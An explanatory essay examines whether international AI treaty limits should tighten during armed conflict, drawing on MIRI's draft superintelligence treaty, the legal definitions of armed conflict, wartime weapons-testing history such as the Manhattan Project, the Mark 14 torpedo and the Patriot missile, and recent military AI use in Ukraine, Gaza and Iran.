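# Should AI treaty limits tighten in wartime? The argument from wartime acceleration

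## What would it mean for AI limits to bind hardest in war?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to restrict how they develop or use artificial intelligence. People have proposed such treaties out of two different fears: that armies will let machines make the decision to kill, and that companies or states will build AI systems so capable that humans lose control of them. War may make both dangers worse, because a state that is fighting may rush development, skip tests and send systems to the front before they are ready. Some conclude that treaty limits should be strictest during armed conflict, although that is also when states most want to break them.

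Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have joined a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs and requires six months of testing before any military AI system enters service. A border dispute turns into fighting, and in the third week A's air force asks to field software that steers a swarm of drones and chooses their targets. The software has had two months of testing, and in one trial the drones attacked a decoy ambulance. A's generals think B is a few weeks from fielding something similar, so they want a waiver of the remaining tests. The treaty could let A grant itself the waiver, hold A to the same six months as in peacetime, or require more of A than it did before the fighting, such as nine months of tests or no new autonomous weapons until the war ends.

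That treaty is hypothetical, since as of December 2026 no binding treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many of the international talks of 2025 were still about agreeing on terms and listing concerns. In November 2026, diplomats in Geneva could not agree to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

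### What a treaty could limit

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, is the easiest thing to quantify. Developers train a model by repeatedly passing data through a network and slightly adjusting its billions of numerical settings. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP; multiplying two decimal numbers is one FLOP. A treaty could cap the total FLOP for a single training run. It could also limit how many chips a state may own or where it may keep them.

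A treaty could also require developers and armies to test how a system behaves before they rely on it. It could also restrict autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A's drones would fit that description. Governments still disagree over how to define these weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and worry that listing "identify" separately would leave too much out.

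War would put pressure on these limits in different ways. A large training run takes weeks or months in a data centre far behind the front, while an official can waive a test with a signature.

For an example of what actual treaty language might look like, there is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The main numbers are these:

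| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance reporting, monitoring and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

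The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would permit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the earliest of them GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

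An H100 is a chip that Nvidia makes for AI work, and an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the same capacity. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the cap affects almost no private individuals. It is meant to make secret training too slow to be worth trying. On the researchers' assumptions about efficiency, sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Linking several clusters together would be faster, but the draft also forbids that.

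The draft covers the other two subjects in less detail. Its technical body may test models trained under the rules, but the purpose is to learn whether the thresholds need changing. MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles lists no duty for an army to finish testing a system before fielding it, and no rule on autonomous weapons. So the draft would not cover A's drones unless building them required exceeding a training limit.

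It does let the head of the technical body change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. This might work well in a war between two smaller states, but in a war between the United States and China, an emergency reduction could not last beyond thirty days unless both agreed to keep it.

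### When a state counts as being at war

Any limit that changes in wartime needs a test for when wartime has begun. International humanitarian law, the rules on how warring states may fight and whom they must protect, already has one. It is in Article 2 of each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, called common Article 2. Under the text in *Geneva Conventions (first three common articles)*, the Conventions apply to "all cases of declared war or of any other armed conflict" between member states, even if those states do not agree that a state of war exists. Every state has now joined the Conventions.

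The drafters left "armed conflict" undefined on purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why in *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024). A government that attacks another can always pretend to be carrying out a police action or defending itself. Arguments about what "war" means can go on forever, but it is harder to deny that there is fighting.

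The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia filled the gap in 1995. In the case of Duško Tadić, it held that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between ...", and also where there is protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups within a state. Under the same passage (IRMCT, *Armed conflict*, in the tribunals' case-law database), the law applies from the start of the conflict until a general conclusion of peace or, in an internal conflict, a peaceful settlement. It covers the whole territory of the warring states, including places that see no combat. An AI treaty that borrowed the Tadić test would therefore cover a data centre a thousand kilometres from the front, even during a ceasefire. It would also cover a government fighting a long insurgency, possibly for decades, which may be more than supporters of stricter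 wartime limits intend.

The test is factual and does not depend on a declaration, but no central authority rules on the facts. The parties classify their own conflicts, and the ICRC makes an independent assessment for its own work.

Lawyers also disagree about how much fighting it takes to start an armed conflict. For the ICRC, when one state uses armed force against another, it makes no difference how long the fighting lasts or how many people die. In a 2010 report, a committee of the International Law Association found little evidence that the Conventions apply without fighting of some intensity. A brief exchange of fire at a border post would probably start an armed conflict on the ICRC's view, but might well not on the committee's. The law is even less clear on cyber attacks. Experts generally accept that a cyber operation with the physical effects of a bombing would count, but the law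 remains unsettled on operations that only disrupt or disable computer systems. An AI treaty could hardly avoid that question, since disabling computers is an obvious way to slow a rival's AI programme.

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets parties respond to a forbidden superintelligence project with cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes. The parties agree in advance not to treat such a strike as aggression. But under humanitarian law, neither the motive for an attack nor its legality affects whether an armed conflict exists. If the draft set stricter limits for belligerents, then on the ICRC's reading a single enforcement raid on a data centre would trigger them, including for the state that launched the raid.

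### Looser, flat or tighter

A limit can loosen or lapse once armed conflict begins. In the example, A's defence ministry would sign the waiver and the drones would fly lawfully.

A flat limit is the same in peace and war. Weapons law has many flat limits. The ICRC lists the bans on stockpiling anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, biological weapons and chemical weapons, all of which apply at all times. The training and chip thresholds in MIRI's draft are also flat, since those articles don't depend on whether anyone is fighting. Under a flat limit, A must test for four more months whether or not there is a war.

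A tightening clause makes a limit stricter once armed conflict begins. Under the draft's numbers, such a clause might lower the training ceiling for belligerents from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, or suspend the special permissions that the technical body can give for larger runs in areas such as medicine. Humanitarian law is a partial precedent. Many of its duties begin with the fighting, and common Article 2 distinguishes them from the provisions that apply in peacetime. But many of those duties concern prisoners of war, occupied land and other things that a state at peace does not have to deal with, whereas a tightening clause would prohibit something the state was lawfully doing the day before.

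### The argument in five premises

The case for tightening clauses depends on five claims:

1. War speeds up AI development.
2. War cuts testing.
3. The resulting harm reaches beyond the belligerents, or nobody can undo it.
4. Belligerents would obey stricter wartime limits, or someone could enforce them.
5. Stricter wartime limits would do better than flat ones.

Faster AI development and shorter testing need not occur together. A state might spend heavily on military AI and test it thoroughly, or it might build nothing new and rush existing systems into service. The combination worries people because faster development produces more untried systems and shorter testing catches fewer of their faults. War might also slow AI down by destroying power stations or diverting chips and engineers to other work, in which case the argument would be much weaker for the most capable models.

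The claim about harm is meant to explain why outsiders should have a say. If A's drones malfunction and kill A's own soldiers, A suffers the harm and has every reason to weigh it. A has less reason to weigh harm that falls on neutral countries. Every death is harm that nobody can undo, so that phrase has to mean something narrower, namely damage that outlasts the war and that no peace settlement could repair. Scher and colleagues have such a case in mind when they treat a superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to every state.

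This creates a difficulty, because all five claims have to be true of the same kind of AI. Skipped tests are easiest to picture with drones and targeting software, and harm to the whole world with frontier models. Someone who combines evidence about testing drones and targeting software with the stakes of frontier models has not yet made the argument for either. The two overlap if, for instance, an army puts a frontier model in charge of its weapons, but that link needs its own evidence. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN also handles military and civilian AI on separate tracks.

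If 10^23 FLOP is the right ceiling during a war, a treaty could set that ceiling permanently, and states would not have to argue about whether a war had begun. A clause that tightens the limit only in wartime would require them to settle that question, but it would allow more freedom in peacetime, which might persuade more states to sign. The clause also gives a government that expects a war a reason to finish its big training runs early.

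The remaining question is whether states would obey the limits, and the stronger the evidence that war makes them speed up development and cut testing, the more reason there is to doubt it. They rush because they want an advantage more urgently when they are fighting, and if A wants its drones badly enough to skip four months of tests, it may well want them badly enough to break a treaty. Penalties may also weaken, since B is already shooting at A and has little left to threaten. A tightening clause lowers the limit just as the wish to exceed it grows, so a belligerent gains more by cheating than it would if the limit stayed at its peacetime level.

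None of this makes the five claims inconsistent. A state may want to race but be unable to, for example because its breakout time (the time it needs to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning the limit) is longer than the war. Or it may fear what it would build. Scher and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence as one that both sides lose, and a government that agreed would keep the limit in its own interest. But that government would not be racing, so the claim that war speeds AI development would be false of it. The hard case is a government that feared the technology enough to sign in peacetime and is now losing a war. That fear may no longer be enough to keep it within the limit, which would then have to depend on physical obstacles or on what other states could still do to that government.

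## Did past wars speed up weapons development and cut short its testing?

Past wars offer a test of the first two premises, at least for older weapons. The best-known example of each comes from the Second World War. The United States exploded an atomic bomb 35 months after setting up a project to build one. Its submarines also spent 21 months of the war firing torpedoes that often ran too deep or failed to explode. Neither example fits the argument as well as it first seems to.

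### The atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An aircraft could carry that much, and it would explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. Britain was already at war, and a government committee code-named MAUD split the research among four universities. In August 1941 the government authorised a bomb programme under the name Tube Alloys.

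The British results helped persuade the Americans, who entered the war that December. The US Army set up what became the Manhattan Project on 13 August 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge the next month. In December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in spring 1943. On 16 July 1945 its scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the Trinity test, and within four weeks American aircraft had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

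At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. It cost nearly $2 billion ($28 billion to $37 billion in 2025 dollars, depending on the price index). Over 90 percent of that went to factories and the uranium and plutonium they made, and less than 10 percent to developing and producing the weapons themselves.

Groves used the money to save time. In 1942 nobody knew which method of separating uranium-235 would work on an industrial scale, or whether it would be easier to make plutonium in reactors. The Army therefore built plants for several methods at once and broke ground before the laboratories had finished their work. This meant skipping tests, and it nearly went wrong. In September 1944 the first full-size plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, stopped about a day after starting up because a by-product of fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction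 going. Luckily, engineers from the chemical company DuPont had insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists wanted, and filling the extra channels solved the problem.

Without the war, the atomic bomb would almost certainly not have existed by 1945. A peacetime American government could hardly have spent $2 billion in secret on an unproven idea. Britain's later project gives a rough idea of how long the work took in peacetime. The government decided on 8 January 1947 to build a bomb and exploded one on 3 October 1952. This took almost twice as long as the American project, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union, however, took only four years from August 1945, without a major war but with the help of stolen American designs. Fear of a rival can evidently speed up weapons development much as war does,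 and a treaty clause that tightens limits only during armed conflict would not apply to a race of that kind.

The American project also continued after its original reason, the fear that Germany would get the bomb first, had gone. In November 1944 a US intelligence mission called Alsos seized papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but hardly anyone else did. By then the Army had spent most of the money, and the plants were about to deliver fissile material. The United States was also still fighting Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September that the bomb might be used against it. So proof that a rival has stopped may not be enough to stop a wartime programme.

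War sped up the German nuclear programme much less. The programme began in 1939 and had some of the world's best physicists, but it never produced a working reactor. By 1942 Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The German army wanted weapons that would affect the current war, and its ordnance office thought a bomb would come too late. American officials were in just as much of a hurry, but they had spare industrial capacity, were not being bombed, and thought they could finish in time. Wartime urgency seems to favour projects that leaders expect to complete before the war ends, and to leave the rest short of resources.

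### Wartime research and wartime factories

The bomb was an unusual project. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) gathered data on every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that paid American civilian scientists to work for the war. They found that the money helped create clusters of technology companies across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and more jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

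*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) looks more closely at OSRD's medical branch. It sorts all of the branch's research contracts, along with biomedical publications from 1930 to 1970, by medical subject, and compares the subjects that received wartime money with those that did not. Subjects that scientists had barely explored before 1940, such as antibiotics, grew fast during and after the war, while established subjects mostly continued as before. Decades later the effect had shrunk to an increase of about 60 percent for new subjects and just under 20 percent for existing ones, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*.

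These effects are large for a programme that cost about as much as four hours of American military operations, but most of them came after the war. Gross and Sampat call the branch's wartime record mixed. Penicillin was the great success. In the early 1940s nobody could make enough to treat one patient, but by 1945 there was enough for all Allied troops and for civilians. Officials may also have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway, so some of the growth might have happened without the programme.

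It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on war. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that when the US military cut its funding of university research in the 1970s, both the number of university scientists and research output fell. This suggests that military funding matters in peacetime too. War may just be when governments are most willing to provide it.

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the Second World War did American industry more harm than good. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined, fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or nearly a fifth in total. It had partly recovered by 1948, but the average for 1941–48 was still a fall of 1.4 percent a year. *The impact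 of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field, 2008) found that productivity in the private economy outside farming also grew more slowly in those years than before or after them.

Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that the main cause was a sudden switch to unfamiliar products. Workers got better at making tanks and bombers, but most of what they learned applied only to those products, and the country stopped making many of them around the end of the war. Field notes that enemy action also cut off supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, petroleum. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, who grew up on the story of wartime production miracles, calls the finding surprising but the book persuasive.

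Field's work is compatible with the war having sped up the atomic bomb. A country can finish a few chosen projects sooner by taking people and materials from everything else, even as its average factory becomes less efficient. The work is mainly a reason not to treat "war speeds up technology" as a general law. Whether war speeds up a particular technology depends on whether it is one of the chosen projects and whether its supplies keep arriving.

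### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

An example from Los Alamos counts against the second premise, that war cuts testing short. Edward Teller, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from each fusion might then cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the idea to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division.

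To find out whether the burning could spread, the physicists compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air at a rate that depends on how often nuclei collide, how many collisions end in fusion and how much energy each fusion releases. The hot electrons in the air lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The burning can spread only if, at some temperature, fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it.

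Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that every close encounter between two nuclei would cause a reaction and that each reaction would release a lot of energy. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a very large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy faster by colliding with the light around them.

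In August 1946, a year after Trinity, Teller and two colleagues wrote up their analysis of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had evidently done some version of it earlier, and Inside Science reports that physicists had ruled out the danger before the test. Still, in the written version, Teller and his colleagues conceded a distant possibility that the air might burn in some other way and called for more work. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with later and larger bombs, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew. A fuller analysis came only in 1979, when two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California showed that neither the air nor the oceans could ever sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times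 as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains.

So a wartime project can take a safety question seriously, but this one was unusually easy to address. A few physicists could work it out on paper, without using scarce materials or delaying the bomb. They would also have died if they were wrong. They did not have to choose between safety and the schedule, as a general asking for a waiver does.

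Los Alamos tested less thoroughly when a test used up scarce material. It ran one full-scale test of the plutonium bomb, at Trinity, and none of the uranium bomb before Hiroshima. It skipped the uranium test partly because its scientists had more confidence in that bomb's simpler design and partly because the factories had made so little uranium-235.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered World War II, had been in development since the 1920s. By the 1920s, warships had outer hulls that could absorb an ordinary torpedo hit. On 30 June 1922, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance told its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, to develop a better exploder. The resulting device sensed a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead under the keel, where the blast could break the ship in two.

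Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, reports that the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance put the torpedo into production after two live shots, one of which failed. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, one shot passed harmlessly under an old submarine and the other sank it. Two shots are far too few to measure reliability, since a torpedo that failed four times out of five would still produce exactly one success in two shots about a third of the time.

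Practice firings never tested the warhead or the exploder, as the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* explains. The Navy replaced the warhead with a water-filled dummy and set the torpedo to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it. The depth measurements were wrong because engineers had placed the depth recorder where the flow of water lowered the pressure, so it showed the torpedo as shallower than it was, according to the Destroyer History Foundation. They then used those readings to calibrate the depth control.

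All of this happened in peacetime. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the bureau had little money for testing. War made the consequences worse. Torpedoes were scarce, so the Navy told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder, hoping that one torpedo would be enough per target. In 1942 submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes. The Navy first credited them with 211 sinkings, but a postwar check of Japanese records reduced the count to 109, according to Defense Media Network, or about one ship for every 13 torpedoes fired.

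Captains complained almost at once. The bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in January 1942, and the team blamed the crews. A staff officer who was there recalled that the team's expert set a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during the inspection and found no fault with the crew's procedures, but still put all the blame on the crew.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, fired torpedoes at a fishing net to see how deep they ran. Matthews, relying on a television documentary, reports that they ran an average of 11 feet deeper than set. According to the same account, the Navy had by then fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, and this was its first controlled test since 1926. The bureau ridiculed the result. Lockwood repeated the test, and on 1 August the Newport station admitted the fault.

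Correcting the depth did not bring many more sinkings, because the depth fault had been hiding a fault in the magnetic exploder, which sometimes went off too early and sometimes not at all. This was partly because the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, which the designers had not allowed for. Some captains switched the exploder off once they were out of sight of land, according to NavWeaps, and in June 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered the whole Pacific Fleet to do the same. Then the number of duds seemed to rise. The contact exploder, now the only one in use, was faulty too. In August 1943 Lockwood had three torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, and a diver recovered one that had not gone off. A glancing hit would set off the exploder, but a square hit crushed a weak part of it first. Machinists solved the problem with a small change to one part.

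Early in 1944 the head of the bureau, Admiral Blandy, ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device without first testing it under conditions as close as possible to battle. He conceded in the order that the bureau could have done much of the work years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. Although the Mark 14 is good evidence that too little testing ruins weapons, it is poor evidence that war reduces testing, because the Navy skipped the tests in peacetime and ran them only when war forced it to.

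### The Patriot missile

The American Patriot system was designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, running for only a few hours at each site before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound, and mostly left it running in one place. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes what happened next.

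The system's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer converted that count into seconds using 24-bit numbers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion was slightly wrong, and the error grew the longer the system stayed on. After 8 hours, the radar's search area was off by about 55 metres. After 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, enough to lose the target. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

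Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and the data reached the project office in Alabama on 11 February. American commanders had refused to use recorders because they thought these might shut the system down. Programmers released a correction on 16 February. Five days later the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long, since officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for the error to cause a failure. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been on for over 100 hours, and the error had grown to 687 metres. The battery did not fire at an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

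No one had expected to use the Patriot that way, so no one had planned, let alone cancelled, a test that would have caught this failure. War often puts weapons into conditions that their makers didn't design or test them for, and does so faster than anyone can repeat the tests. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict and ran an endurance test for long operation afterwards.

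In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot failed in the opposite way, by firing when it should not have. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later pointed out that the electronic signals friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had worked badly in many earlier exercises. The armed forces had seen this weakness when they tested the equipment but had not fixed it.

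### Why tests get cut, and what combat corrects

These cases still show several ways in which war can cut testing short, most obviously by imposing a deadline. A delay that would cost money in peacetime can leave people exposed to enemy attack in war. Withholding the Patriot in 1991 until it had run for 100 hours in a laboratory would have left Dhahran with no missile defence. Fielding a weapon before the tests are complete is sometimes the right decision, so officials find it easy to defend.

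Testing also uses up weapons, which matters most when they are scarce, because each torpedo fired at a net leaves one fewer for submarines to fire at ships. Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. The magnetic exploder was a secret project on an island that tightly restricted visitors, and submarine patrol reports circulated so narrowly that few people in the Navy could see how common the failures were.

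Waivers matter only where a rule requires the test. In 1941 no American law required realistic testing before a weapon entered service, so the Navy needed no one's permission to skip it. Matthews thinks such a law, with independent evaluators, would have kept the Mark 14 from being used in the war with its three faults. Armies now have such rules, so an army in a hurry is more likely to use a waiver, as in current US policy on autonomous weapons.

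But war also creates pressure to test weapons. Combat is a harsher test than any proving ground, and the people who depend on a weapon want it to work. Lockwood tested torpedoes because captains kept complaining. Wartime agencies also don't always skimp on testing when they are in a hurry. OSRD's medical branch valued speed over scientific interest, but it still organised and paid for clinical trials of penicillin before helping to expand production to the levels the military needed.

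How fast combat corrects a fault varies enormously:

| Fault | First warnings | Official response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 running too deep | December 1941 | Fault admitted, August 1942 | 8 months |
| Mark 14 magnetic exploder | December 1941 | Switched off, June 1943 | 18 months |
| Mark 14 contact exploder | December 1941 | Corrected, September 1943 | 21 months |
| Patriot clock error | 11 February 1991 | New software at Dhahran, 26 February 1991 | 15 days |

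The Patriot correction was faster largely because Israeli crews had recorded data and the programmers believed it. The torpedo crews could offer only their own accounts, and the bureau that had designed the weapon judged their complaints. Software is also easier to replace than hardware, although in 1991 the Army still had to find aircraft and trucks to deliver it. An army that can send an update by radio might save most of those ten days, but it could also send a new fault to every unit at once.

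Some faults leave no time for correction. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived the first one to fix the mistake. Other faults appear only in rare conditions or after a system has run for a long time, and a short war may produce those conditions just once, at the worst moment. An enemy who discovers a weakness may also keep it secret and save it for a decisive battle.

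Faults that hurt someone other than the user are probably the least likely to be corrected in combat. Submarine crews complained about the Mark 14 torpedo because they were risking their lives to fire it. A crew has less reason to complain about a weapon that attacks too readily, and the civilians it hits cannot complain to its designers. Before the Trinity test, the Army kept the plan secret from the people living downwind, so they could not object to the fallout. If state A fielded its drones after two months of testing and they missed B's tanks, A's soldiers would report the problem within days. If the drones attacked ambulances behind B's lines, the first reports would come from B, and A's generals would have a strong incentive to call them propaganda.

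## What have recent wars and rearmament done to the testing of military AI?

Since 2022 armies have fielded AI much faster than before, but it is harder to show that they have tested it less. A ministry that approves a drone in 30 days instead of two years may have dropped some tests, or it may have cut the time applications spend waiting. Only dropped or weakened tests support the claim that war cuts testing, but most of the public evidence is about speed.

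### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's most common attack drone is a small quadcopter loaded with explosives. A pilot flies it by radio while watching the view from its camera. Russian jamming broke that radio link and made many of these drones miss. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, describes how engineers got around the problem by letting software handle the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works. A cheap chip on the drone then follows the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost.

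*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, out of nearly 2 million built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the army wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025.

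A human still chose the target, so these were not autonomous weapons. In an interview for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine.

The government also shortened its approval process. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said that approving one or two drones used to take up to two years, but that the ministry had cleared seven in 30 days under new rules, Egypt Independent reported. Another simplified scheme cut the wait from months to days, according to Ukrinform's *Ministry of Defense greenlights operation of several new drones*. These numbers don't show which checks, if any, officials left out.

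One change clearly did remove a check. Ukraine can now accept drones without sending state representatives, relying instead on a quality certificate that the manufacturer issues for each drone (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*). Sayenko Kharenko's legal guide, *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, confirms that the certificate replaces standard state quality assurance. But the check was narrow. The certificate guarantees that a drone matches the manufacturer's own specification, which does not show that its software can tell a tank from a tractor.

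Even a thorough test of that software would soon be out of date, because the results may not apply once the model is retrained. Ukrainian firms train small models on small sets of images and retrain them often to keep up with changes in Russian camouflage and decoys.

Little is known about how often these drones hit the wrong thing. The 70–80 percent figure measures successes, and Bondar adds that the drones are not very precise, since soldiers expect them to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. One company had sold over 15,000 copies of its targeting software, according to a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. Its representative said that three tanks had definitely been destroyed, along with many supply targets, but that electronic warfare around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike by sight. Some of the software's mistakes therefore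 go unseen because of the same jamming that made it necessary.

### Target selection in Gaza and Iran

The AI that drew the most attention in Gaza and Iran helped choose targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Israel's Lavender among the AI command systems that armies have already deployed. Most of what outsiders know about how Israel used it comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine +972 in April 2024. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

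The officers said the army tested the system about two weeks into the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct, and commanders then approved its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

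The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers are right, however, the army still tested the system, but the war led commanders to accept a lower score. A rule that only required a test would not have prevented that.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at the same time. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The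 statement does not include how long reviewers spend on each target or how often they reject the software's suggestions.

Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data was outdated. Old records would have misled a human analyst too, so the strike is weak evidence that anyone failed to test the model. The pace may still have contributed, because someone with more time might have noticed that the record was old.

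American targeting doctrine may give AI a larger role in the future. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarizes Western reporting in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) and says the revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action under human control, whereas under present rules people take that step. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed years of study.

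### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

The best evidence of weaker testing comes from the United States and predates the war with Iran. Since 1983 a Pentagon office called Operational Test and Evaluation has independently judged whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. By law, no weapon system can go into full production without its approval, according to CBS News. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by saying that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

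The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. A year later, Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff, who were responsible for 173 weapons programmes, told the auditors that they had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. They also worried that the armed services might use a fast-track route to avoid some tests. The office was overseeing only 15 programmes on that route in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

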